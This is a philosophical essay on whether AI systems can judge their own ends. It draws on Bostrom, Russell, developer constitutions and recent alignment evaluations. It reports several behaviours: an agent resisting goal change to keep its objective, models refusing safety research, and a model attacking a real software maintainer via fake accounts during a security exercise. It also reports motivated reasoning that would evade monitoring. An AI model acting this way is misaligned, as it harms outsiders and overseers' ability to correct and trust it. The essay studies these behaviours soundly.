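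### Predicting what one's own rules will lead to

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis defines wisdom more formally. People plan by working backwards from an outcome they want to an action that would cause it. If X causes Y, a planning rule has the form Y → X. Wisdom means predicting what will actually happen to someone who uses that rule, so it has the form (Y → X) → Y.

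Suppose a woman with an early appointment is enjoying a book at one in the morning. She reasons that another chapter will take only fifteen minutes, which won't make her noticeably more tired. But last week she reasoned the same way after every chapter and was still reading at 6:40. It would be wise for her to predict that the same reasoning will keep her up again, and to go to sleep now.

The reasoning works just as well for a burglar who always thinks he has time for one more house. Last month he kept going until dawn, and a milkman nearly caught him. A wise burglar goes home after the third house, but the prediction gives him no reason to ask whether he should be burgling houses.

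Another of Ruthenis's examples involves a change of ends. Someone offers a pacifist a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to kill, and he can repeat the deal as often as he likes. He thinks he could safely take ten pills and give the money to charity. A wiser pacifist foresees that after ten pills, he will be 10% more willing to kill when he decides whether to take more. He might then think 20% acceptable, and so on up to 100%.

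Here wisdom protects an end that most of us think is good. But suppose someone offers a contract killer the same money to take pills that make him less willing to kill. He too foresees that each dose will make the next one seem more acceptable until he can no longer do his job, and he refuses. Both men correctly predict how their ends would change, and both use their present ends to decide whether the change would be bad. Under Ruthenis's definition, neither has a reason to examine those ends.

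Ruthenis seems to accept that wisdom, as he describes it, leaves ends unexamined. He calls it an additional trick for making correct plans or inferences, and expects any AI system capable of long-term planning in many areas to pursue it. Something that helps with nearly any plan is unlikely to favour good ends over bad ones. He imagines a highly capable system, built to act on the surface meaning of commands, that is ordered to "earn as much money as possible, by any means necessary". He thinks it would find a wise way to carry out the order but would not question the order unless someone had designed it to.

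Ruthenis treats thinking about values as part of philosophy. Someone who dislikes stealing, killing and making people cry may work out that she wants, in general, not to hurt people. Ruthenis admits that she also has to decide which of her impulses to leave out, such as violent ones, and that this brings in an "ought" that other kinds of philosophical reasoning lack. A contract killer doing the same exercise might leave out his occasional feelings of pity.

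### Noticing a harm and counting it as a reason

Defenders of procedural accounts can fairly say that these accounts allow people to judge ends, even though they don't mention doing so. They can also say that taking other people's perspectives is one of the main ways people discover that a goal is harmful. Richardson's politician made that discovery this way, and Ron might resign if he spent an evening at the shelter.

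This is a good defence of teaching people to reason in these ways, because most people already care about others to some extent. But suppose three consultants spend the same evening at the shelter and listen equally carefully to a woman who will have to sleep in her car if it closes. One of them resigns. Another notes that she isn't registered to vote and goes back to his polling data. The third hates homeless people and is delighted that the policy will hurt them as much as he had hoped. All three understand what will happen to her, and the third may understand it best.

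So noticing a harm is different from counting it as a reason to stop. Realists such as Parfit could say that two of the consultants are reasoning badly, because they know about her suffering but fail to see that it is a reason against the policy. They may be right, but then the important step is recognising the reason, and taking her perspective only gives the consultants a chance to do so.

Viewpoint balancing comes closest to including that step, because it involves integrating other people's interests as well as recognising them. Whether it does so depends on what integrating an interest means. If it means fitting the interest into one's picture of the situation, all three consultants can do it. If it means giving the interest some weight in the decision, the two who carry on have failed to do it, but that is a failure to care about something, which is a matter of ends.

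Balancing interests seems a very modest value to build in, one that the monk and the stockbroker could both accept, but people who agree to it still have to decide whose interests count and how much. Johnson and colleagues themselves mention disagreement about whether to increase people's average or total well-being, or to care for the whole biosphere. A procedural account was appealing partly as a way to avoid these questions.

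It also matters for Johnson and colleagues' hope that wise AI would care about the common good as wise people do. The players who gave more after thinking may have done so because reflection reminded them of other people, whom they already cared about. An AI system could learn the same habits of reflection without caring about other people.

### Building in good ends, or building in the question

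Jordan Arel, who writes about AI and wisdom, avoids the problem by making good final ends part of the definition of wisdom. On Arel's account, a good final end includes what a person wants and leaves out what she doesn't, balances the important kinds of value, doesn't make her give up something much better, and is one that she and everyone else will be glad she achieved. Ron's victory fails this test because the people in the shelter won't be glad of it. Gordon's soap probably fails too, since he could have done so much else with his life.

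This catches harmful and trivial ends, but nobody can apply it without first deciding which kinds of value are important. Raters who disagreed about that would give the same person different scores. A person can also have good ends without examining them. Ellen, the baker who visits her widowed neighbour because her mother always did the same, could meet most of Arel's conditions without ever having considered her ends.

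Under Ruthenis's definition, examining final ends is not part of wisdom, though a wise person might still do it as philosophy. The Berlin criteria and Johnson and colleagues' six strategies allow for this examination but don't require it. If concern for the common good is essential to wisdom, as it is in many of the models Johnson and colleagues describe, a wise person must at least avoid ends that conflict with the common good, which is hard to do reliably without sometimes examining those ends.

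A procedural account can also require people to examine their ends directly, as Tiberius's does. Researchers could add a seventh strategy, asking whether the goal is worth pursuing and who would be worse off if one achieved it. As with the other six, raters could check whether people had asked this without having to agree on the answer themselves. Johnson and colleagues already suggest something close to this, testing AI systems on whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. With the seventh strategy added, Ron would have to think about the shelter before he counted as wise, but he could think about it at length and still prefer to win.

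## Whether a system with a fixed objective can be wise

Ron can ask whether his client ought to win, even if he seldom does. An AI system that has been given a goal may seem unable to ask this about its own goal. In 2020 Tsai, who thinks of wisdom as a skill, set out an argument to this effect in order to answer it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody is genuinely wise who cannot deliberate about the final goal of the field they work in.
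2. An intelligent agent cannot deliberate about that goal.
3. So an intelligent agent cannot be genuinely wise.
4. An artificially wise system would be, at its core, an intelligent agent.
5. So it could not be genuinely wise.

Suppose a hospital gives a scheduling system the manager's target, the lowest possible average wait. By this argument, the system might arrange waiting lists very well but could not be wise, because it could not deliberate about whether a hospital should aim at a low average wait.

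Tsai rejects the conclusion and holds that artificial wisdom is possible in principle and in practice. Tsai's later view of human experts suggests one way to resist the second premise, since the system at least specifies its goal when it works out whose waits count towards the average. But the system, like the surgeon with her elderly patient, can do this without evaluating whether the goal is worth having.

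### Testing the premises

The first premise requires deliberation about ends, which seems too strong. It would mean that Ellen is not wise if she cannot deliberate about whether her neighbour's loneliness matters, however good her judgment is. If Aristotle is right that we do not deliberate about ends, it may mean that nobody is wise. It is more plausible that the wise must be able to judge the goal, whether or not they deliberate about it.

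Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, give a less demanding definition of practical wisdom. They define it within a domain, as the knowledge, understanding and skill that help someone discover truths about that domain and make better decisions in it. A wise person needs broad knowledge and an awareness of her own limits, but she can be wise about tennis and foolish about everything else. Karlan and Allen designed this concept for people who work with AI, such as the employee who was supposed to be watching the road when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They leave open how much moral content the concept should have.

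By a similar standard, the scheduling system could be wise about waiting lists if it accounted for which clinics overrun and passed unusual cases to a human. This is a reasonable use of the word, but most people would stop calling the system wise if it kept lowering the average wait at the expense of patients with heart failure.

The other two premises seem to use "intelligent" in different ways. The premise that an intelligent agent cannot judge its final goal is plausible only if the agent has skill in reaching goals and no other abilities. But the premise that an artificially wise system would be intelligent at its core allows it to have other abilities too. Similarly, a judge is at her core a lawyer, and lawyers as such cannot sentence anyone, but it does not follow that judges can't.

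A defender of the argument could reply that an AI system cannot have the further ability because its designers have fixed its objective. Whether this is true depends on what they fixed.

### What is fixed in a language model

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers so that its outputs score better on some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word of a text or how highly people rate its answers. The model does not choose this measure, but the measure is normally not used after training. It shaped the model somewhat as natural selection shaped us, and people who know they evolved to leave descendants can still decide not to have children. So a fixed training measure does not prevent a model from judging ends, though it can distort the judgments. If raters preferred flattering answers, the model may judge its users' goals to be more sensible than they are.

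Training gives a model dispositions, such as a readiness to help or a reluctance to deceive, which are stored in its weights. The weights usually stay the same while people use the model, so if it concludes in one conversation that a goal is worthless, it will start the next with its old dispositions, unless someone has stored the conclusion where the model can read it. This limits how far it can revise its ends. But the model also relies on these dispositions to judge ends, just as Ellen relies on her upbringing. They would hinder that judgment only if training had produced, for example, a model that treated every request as beyond question.

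The hospital might instead write its target into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. This does little to fix the model's objective, because the model can assess the target like any other sentence and point out that an average doesn't show who is waiting longest. Models already refuse some goals that users give them.

Developers may also give a model standing rules, such as always stopping when told to. These mostly restrict how it acts on its judgments, just as a civil servant can apply a regulation while thinking it foolish. A rule against discussing the target at all would go further, because language models do much of their reasoning in writing. Forbidding a model to write about a question may come close to forbidding it to consider the question.

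Of these four, only the dispositions and certain unusual rules could keep a current language model from assessing ends. The objection that such a model never really judges anything, and only repeats what people have written about hospital targets, would apply equally to a model with no fixed objective.

### Bostrom on intelligence and goals

The argument better fits a system that does everything for the sake of a single goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. He thinks such a system could be extremely intelligent. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be.

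Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. This makes his orthogonality thesis easy to accept, because a system can search for the best plan to achieve any goal. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

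Bostrom's orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's view that reason alone cannot move us to act, but it does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can move people to act, a system might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom also takes no side on whether Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is irrational. Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires only skill at planning, and the man could be an excellent planner either way.

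Bostrom himself applies the thesis to wisdom, warning against assuming that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would have the final values we associate with wisdom, such as concern for others, humility and a taste for simple pleasures. He also thinks people might deliberately build one with these values. His thesis therefore implies that intelligence does not guarantee good judgment about ends, but Tsai's second premise requires the much stronger claim that intelligence rules it out.

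### Why an agent might keep a pointless goal

Another of Bostrom's arguments comes closer to supporting that premise. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it.

Suppose a system whose only objective is to calculate pi expects to produce a trillion new digits this year. Its engineers propose to change its objective to forecasting floods, which would reduce its output to about a million digits. The system may predict accurately how many lives the forecasts would save. But it compares the two futures by the number of digits, so it has a reason to resist the change. Ruthenis's pacifist and the contract killer refused their pills for similar reasons.

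The system has considered giving up its final goal, but only by asking how well doing so would serve that goal. It has no standard that could show that calculating a trillion digits isn't worthwhile.

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might change its final goals anyway:

- It may want others to trust it, and so make keeping its promises a final goal.
- Other agents may care what its goals are, which can give it a reason to please or frustrate them.
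- Part of its goal may take up more storage than it is likely to be worth.
- It may already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

In the first three cases, the agent would be like Hubin's Amelia, who had an instrumental reason to stop valuing a good relationship with her mother. The wish to become compassionate is more like Jane's wish to love music. One could imagine a system whose goal is to have whatever goals are best. It would resist losing that goal, but it could revise all its others if it had a way to tell which goals are best.

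In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejects what he calls "the finality argument", the claim that a rational agent will never change its final goal. He thinks a system with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and so would not pursue just any goal people gave it.

Totschnig considers this incontrovertible, but Hubin would dispute it, since on his view final ends need no further support. A system could know everything philosophers have written about value and still care only about digits. Totschnig argues that the system would find new values whichever of the main theories about the source of values is correct, including the theory that values come from the subject's own will. But if values do come from the subject's will, a system that wills only digits already has its value.

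Totschnig also notes that people change their final goals, for instance when someone gives up a political cause for her family. Defenders of the finality argument answer that human minds are a jumble of instincts and social influences, and that she never had a truly final goal. Totschnig accepts that this is partly right. But this answer limits the finality argument to systems that do have a truly final goal. A language model trained on the writings of millions of people, and then on several kinds of feedback, looks more like that jumble than like the calculator of pi.

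In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig from the standpoint of computer science. She points out that no agent predicts the world perfectly, so an agent that would never knowingly change its utility function might still do so by accident. Practical systems may also settle for a good enough action or avoid risks, instead of always choosing the action with the highest expected utility. These points weaken the claim that goals will never change. But an agent that loses its goal through a miscalculation has not judged whether the goal was worth pursuing.

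Dennis also describes a system that always aims to serve humanity but makes paper clips only while people need more of them, then switches to producing something else. Its highest goal never changes, yet it assesses every goal below that one. On the skill theory, a wise person is much the same, because she always aims to live well. So a fixed final goal does not by itself exclude wisdom. It matters how much remains to be worked out once the goal is set, which is nearly everything if the goal is to serve humanity but almost nothing if it is to calculate pi.

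### Müller and Cannon on two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument that AI threatens human survival relies on two senses of "intelligence". One premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which allows such a system to have a goal that is disastrous for us.

According to Müller and Cannon, the premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes thinking about what goals to pursue. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill in achieving goals. If the two premises use different senses of "intelligence", the conclusion does not follow. If they use the same sense, Müller and Cannon argue, at least one premise is false.

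One reply is that instrumental intelligence would be dangerous on its own. To turn the world into paper clips, a system would have to plan, invent and predict people's behaviour better than we can, which are all instrumental skills. Bostrom similarly says that systems may fall short of demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful.

Müller and Cannon might object that a system could not outwit people at everything unless it could think about goals as people do. That is probably true, since it would have to follow our reasoning to predict us. But it could follow that reasoning without being moved by it, as with the consultant who hated homeless people. A system could write an excellent essay on why paper clips are not worth a single life and still pursue its goal of making them.

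This reply defends the argument about danger by describing a system that few people would call wise. Whitcomb might call such a system wise if it really knew how to live well.

### Petersen on goals too complex to program

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that most goals would force a system to reason about ends. Even "maximise paper clips" is unclear. A programmer would have to say whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap. The most important question is whether something still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. No one could settle all such questions in advance, so the system would have to learn what its goal is. Petersen thinks learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it.

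Petersen raises a difficulty that he calls Hume's dilemma. If the system corrects its final goal by some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the system has learned nothing. His later paper *Machines learning values* (2020) lists this dilemma among the main philosophical problems for designing AI systems that learn values.

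His answer in the earlier paper is that the standard can be coherence, which has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal. For example, if the system finds that its goal both requires and forbids very short paper clips, it has to resolve the conflict. This is close to Richardson's way of revising ends and has the same weakness. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks as much suffering as possible. He therefore adds an argument about what the system would believe:

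1. To carry out long plans, it must cooperate with its future selves, who share its goals.
2. Software can copy and modify itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant with the same goals.
3. It will see that its designers aimed it at something, just as it aims its descendants. It will therefore look for a version of its goal that they would recognise, such as making paper clips that people can use.
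4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's either.
5. Trying to make one's goals cohere with everybody's goals is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The third step doesn't follow. A man may know that his parents had him so that someone would take over the farm, and still become a dentist without having misunderstood his own goals. A system could likewise learn exactly what its designers wanted and give it no weight. The fourth step doesn't follow either, because things can be very different without a sharp line between them. There is no sharp line between a hill and a valley, but water collects only in the valley. The system could give its designers' goals great weight and strangers' goals hardly any.

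Petersen estimates a chance of about 30% that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical. He admits that simple goals may be an exception. If someone defined a paper clip by its exact alloy, shape and size, the system might have nothing to learn about its goal, and we would be in serious trouble.

Totschnig thinks that even exact measurements can change their meaning. The metre is defined by how far light travels in a vacuum in a given fraction of a second, and a system might revise the physics behind that definition. He compares this with receiving orders about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released in burning. We would have to either give up or work out what the people who gave the orders would have wanted had they known modern chemistry. His argument is a good reason to doubt that any goal is completely precise. But the scheduling system could revise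 its physics many times without finding anything wrong with a low average wait.

### The cook in the burning house

In *Where lies the grail?*, Hasselberger and Lott (2023) imagine a skilful cook who is making an omelette when the fire alarm sounds. He refuses to leave until the omelette is done, although the house is burning down.

Hasselberger and Lott use the example of the cook to distinguish efficient task-completion from what they call intelligent engagement in an activity. Completing a task efficiently means bringing about the result that defines success in it. Engaging in an activity intelligently also requires understanding when, where, how and why to do it, given what else is happening and what else one could do. The cook may know exactly how quickly fire spreads, but he fails to recognise that no omelette is worth his life. Hasselberger and Lott regard the ability to recognise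 such things as common sense, and wisdom as a more perfect form of it. On their account, a wise person also has good ends and judges correctly what different goals are worth.

Their main example of an AI system that only completes tasks is AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess better than any human. It would keep playing brilliantly while its data centre burned down. They also mention a program trained to play Tetris that learned to pause the game so that it could not lose, which made playing pointless.

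One could give the cook a rule to leave when the alarm sounds. But he would keep cooking if a friend came in sobbing, so he would need another rule for that, and another for when the police knocked. Each rule would save him from one mistake because somebody else had already judged what mattered in that case.

Running out of the house would not show that he was wise, either. Suppose his only final goal is to make as many omelettes as possible in his lifetime. If he is intelligent in Bostrom's sense, he will leave at once, because he can't make more omelettes if he dies. Bostrom expects most agents with long-term goals to have such a reason to survive. But this cook would leave his daughter upstairs unless she could help him make more omelettes. To tell him apart from someone who recognises what matters, we need a case in which saving himself is not the right thing to do.

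The cook goes wrong because he cares only about omelettes, not because his goal is fixed. If his fixed goal were to look after his family, he would put down the pan and go upstairs.

Hasselberger and Lott doubted that the AI systems of 2023 had values in the way people do. For a person, valuing cooking involves seeing how much it matters compared with friendship, health and the rest of her life. A present-day language model would tell the cook to leave and could explain why his daughter matters more than his breakfast, whereas AlphaZero can't consider the question. But good advice is weaker evidence than good conduct, as Leon showed, and a system that gives this advice might still overlook the smoke during a long task of its own.

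Hasselberger and Lott leave open whether anyone could or should build a wise machine. But they reject the idea that engineers could first build a machine with human-level intelligence and then add its values. They think nobody can act intelligently without already taking some things to be better than others. Bostrom could agree, because the machine that calculates pi also ranks outcomes, by how many digits of pi they yield.

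### Stuart Russell's uncertain machines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that engineers should stop giving AI systems fixed objectives. Wright and Sparks (2023) describe his reasons in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. People find it hard to state their objectives precisely enough to avoid harmful surprises, as King Midas discovered when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Stuart Russell proposes that machines should pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain about what those are. Such machines would have a reason to ask before acting and to let us switch them off.

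Suppose the hospital's scheduling system assigns a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that the manager wants the lowest possible average wait, and 0.5 to the hypothesis that she wants nobody to come to harm by waiting. It has calculated that moving staff from complex cases to simple ones would lower the average. Say this plan is worth 10 if she wants a low average and −30 if she wants to prevent harm. Acting at once then has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −30) = −10, which is worse than doing nothing.

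The system could ask her first. If she wants to prevent harm, she has a 0.9 chance of objecting to the plan. If she wants a low average, she has a 0.1 chance of objecting anyway, perhaps because the staff dislike being moved. If the system goes ahead only when she approves, the expected value is (0.5 × 0.9 × 10) + (0.5 × 0.1 × −30) = 3, so asking is the best option.

She objects. The objection was nine times likelier if she wants to prevent harm, so the probability of that hypothesis rises to

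(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1)] = 0.9.

The plan is now worth (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × −30) = −26, and the system drops it. If the system had started out certain that she wanted a low average, her objection would not have changed its estimate.

This system improves on one that only minimises the average, but it has learned what the manager wants, not whether it is worth wanting. Suppose the hospital replaces her with the manager who wants a low average for its own sake. The system again starts by giving each possible aim a probability of 0.5, and it proposes to treat the sickest patients first, which would raise the average. He objects, and the objection is nine times more likely if he wants a low average than if he doesn't. By the same calculation, the probability that he wants a low average rises to 0.9. A second, independent objection of the same strength would raise it to about 0.99.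 The system would become more certain of his aim and serve it more effectively.

Stuart Russell could reply that the system should also learn what the patients want. They would object to waiting longer. But the system would have to decide how much their wishes count against the manager's, and it could not work that out from more evidence about what each person wants. Its final goal of giving people what they want would still be fixed.

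Wright and Sparks note that Stuart Russell recognises that doing what people want is not always good. They think a machine should assess for itself which ends are good, and that a machine which pursues pointless ends is not really intelligent, however well it satisfies people. They use "intelligent" in a more demanding sense than Bostrom does, so this part of the disagreement is largely verbal. They also argue that their approach better explains why a machine should be uncertain. For example, the scheduling system might be 99% sure that the new manager wants a low average and still strongly doubt that he ought to want one.

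It is harder to say how the system would resolve that doubt. The manager's objection is evidence of what he wants, but people disagree about what would be evidence that an end is good. A system might also reach the wrong answer and resist correction, whereas Stuart Russell's design is meant to ensure that machines let people switch them off.

A system could instead conclude that the target is poor, tell the hospital why, and leave the decision to the people in charge. People who think Leon isn't wise because he doesn't act on what he knows may hesitate to call this system wise. But Leon ignores his own good advice because he likes the races. A junior doctor who argues against a target and then works toward it anyway, because she might be wrong and the decision isn't hers, may be showing good judgment, at least while the target does no serious harm.

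## What AI developers ask of their systems about ends

A scheduling system that tells the hospital its target is a poor one has judged an end, even if it leaves the decision to the staff. It could also decline to pursue the target, or replace it with another.

A system that concludes a low average wait is a bad target could respond in several ways. It might keep quiet and lower the average anyway, or tell the manager its view first and then lower it. It might refuse to draw up the lists. Or it might schedule patients by how ill they are while reporting that it is working on the average, which would replace the manager's end with its own. Telling her about the switch would be more honest, but it would still take the decision away from her.

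### Refusing a request

Developers want their systems to refuse some requests, which already requires a good deal of judgment. Suppose Felix asks a chatbot to help him write a letter to his aunt that kindly mentions that his cousins have not visited since Easter. He lets slip that he hopes she will leave the house to him instead of his cousins. Another nephew might ask for the same letter because he wants the family to see more of each other. A filter that looks for forbidden words would let both requests through. To help one nephew and refuse the other, the chatbot has to work out what the letter is for and whether it should help with that.

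In the plainest cases, such as defrauding the elderly, the developers may have already judged the end by writing a rule against it, which the chatbot only applies. But Felix hasn't asked for help with fraud, and no list of rules will cover the details of his case, such as the cousins and Easter. If the developers want the chatbot to refuse him anyway, they need it to assess an end that they never considered.

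### Three companies' documents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how it wants them to behave in a document it calls a constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new version, published in January 2026, as a move away from a simple list of rules. Anthropic writes in the constitution that it wants Claude to be good and wise, and that it cares more about how Claude handles real situations than about how it theorises about morality.

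The January constitution allows Claude to disagree with anyone, including Anthropic, about what is good. Claude may say so, and it may refuse to help with something it finds seriously wrong, as a conscientious objector would. But it may not deceive the people it works for, sabotage the work, or resist shutdown or retraining.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the versions from late 2025, a model should point out when a request seems to work against what the user wants overall, then respect the user's decision. It should refuse some harmful requests and be open about refusing. It must not adopt any goal beyond those that follow from its instructions and the Spec, and should not even act directly to benefit humanity unless told to.

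An instrumentalist could accept much of the judging OpenAI asks for here, because the model weighs a request against the user's other ends. If Gordon wants to tour Albania for hotel soap, the model might remind him that he is also saving for a flat, but this gives it no reason to tell him that soap is a poor goal. OpenAI's limits on harm go beyond what the user wants, but OpenAI set those limits itself.

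Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026, which it means to guide its models from 2027. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft wants humans to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence. A model could fit that aim without judging any ends, because the hospital would also stay in control of a system that lowered the average wait exactly as the manager ordered.

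Anthropic and OpenAI both rule out a model replacing the end it is given with one of its own. They differ more over how far a model should have its own values to judge by. Anthropic worries that a model trained only to conform would have nothing else to restrain it if it stopped conforming. The opposite worry is that a model with its own values may be firmly attached to the wrong ones. Anthropic takes a middle position, which it admits carries some of both risks.

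### Why stop at objecting

The main argument for this limit, given in Anthropic's constitution, is that people cannot yet check whether an AI system's judgment is good enough to trust. The hospital can compare the waits its system predicted with the actual waits, but it has no similar way to check the system's opinion that the target is bad.

Suppose the system holds that opinion, and let *p* be the chance that it is right. If it schedules by medical need instead, say the hospital gains 10 if the system is right and loses 40 if it is wrong, perhaps because money for nurses depended on the target. If the system only objects, the staff act on a sound objection half the time, so on average the hospital gains 5 when the system is right. When it is wrong, they lose 1 in wasted time. The expected values are:

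- Replacing the target: 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40
- Objecting: 5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1

Replacing the target is better than objecting only if *p* is above about 0.89. When *p* is 0.95, replacing the target is worth 7.5 and objecting is worth 4.7. When *p* is 0.6, replacing it is worth −10 and objecting is worth 2.6. If the hospital thinks it is equally likely to have either of these two systems, replacing the target is worth −1.25 on average and objecting is worth 3.65. Asking the system how sure it is will not help much, because a poor judge may be as confident as a good one. And if four hundred hospitals use the same model, it may make the same mistake in all of them.

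The result depends on the numbers. If the target were killing patients and the staff ignored every objection, it could be better to let even a fairly unreliable system replace the target. So the limit will sometimes require a system that is right to stand by, a drawback Anthropic says in the constitution that it accepts. The argument also weakens as people get better at checking what systems value.

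A critic might add that refusing also means acting on a judgment. If the system's judgment is too unreliable for it to replace an end, it is not obvious why anyone should rely on it to decline one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research, citing concerns about where it was heading among other reasons. If those concerns were mistaken, the refusals held up useful work. The best answer to the critic is that people can see a refusal, argue with it and get the work done some other way, whereas if the system secretly substituted another end, they might not find out for months.

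### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies have argued in public about how much people should eventually let AI decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational and perhaps unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

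Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

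Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He complained that Axios's report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), while Axios stood by its story.

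The comparison with cars works for means because the passenger chooses the destination, nearly everybody wants to arrive alive, and crash figures show who drives better. There is no comparable measure of whether a town should spend its money on a clinic or a school. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Those systems would be judging ends, even if they derived their standards from human values, as he suggested.

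His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it doesn't match the distinction between ends and means. No one would say that a system designing a cancer drug from start to finish is governing. But it still has to make judgments about ends, such as how much nausea is acceptable for an extra month of life, which patients disagree about.

### Whether models act on what they say

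In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran a security exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press the person in charge of the project to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

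The end the testers set was acceptable, but the model chose the wrong means, much as the hospital manager would by turning patients away. So the incident is evidence about whether a model lets other ends, such as not harming strangers, limit the one it is working on.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

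With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

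This looks like the case of Leon, who gives good advice but goes to the races. Leon, however, knows at the racecourse that he is wasting his life, and it is less clear that the models' better judgment figured in their reasoning while they attacked. They reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

When Mythos 5 did think about the maintainer, it often convinced itself that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that an AI was running the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion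 lets them finish the task, but they admit their evidence is indirect.

Either way, a developer who tested the model's judgment only by asking it questions would have trusted that judgment far too much. Reading its reasoning might not have helped much. In a separate incident, the same model's bad arguments made its behaviour look acceptable, so Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed it.

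Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see how often each would try to attack somebody outside the exercise. When a model did not go through with an attack, they recorded the main reason it gave.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
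| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that it shouldn't attack. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack wouldn't work, so it might do worse where attacking is easier.

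Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs. The newer models may have better values, or they may be better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, so it may have thought there was nobody to harm. These explanations all come from the models' own reasoning, and the researchers say it is unclear how to verify them.

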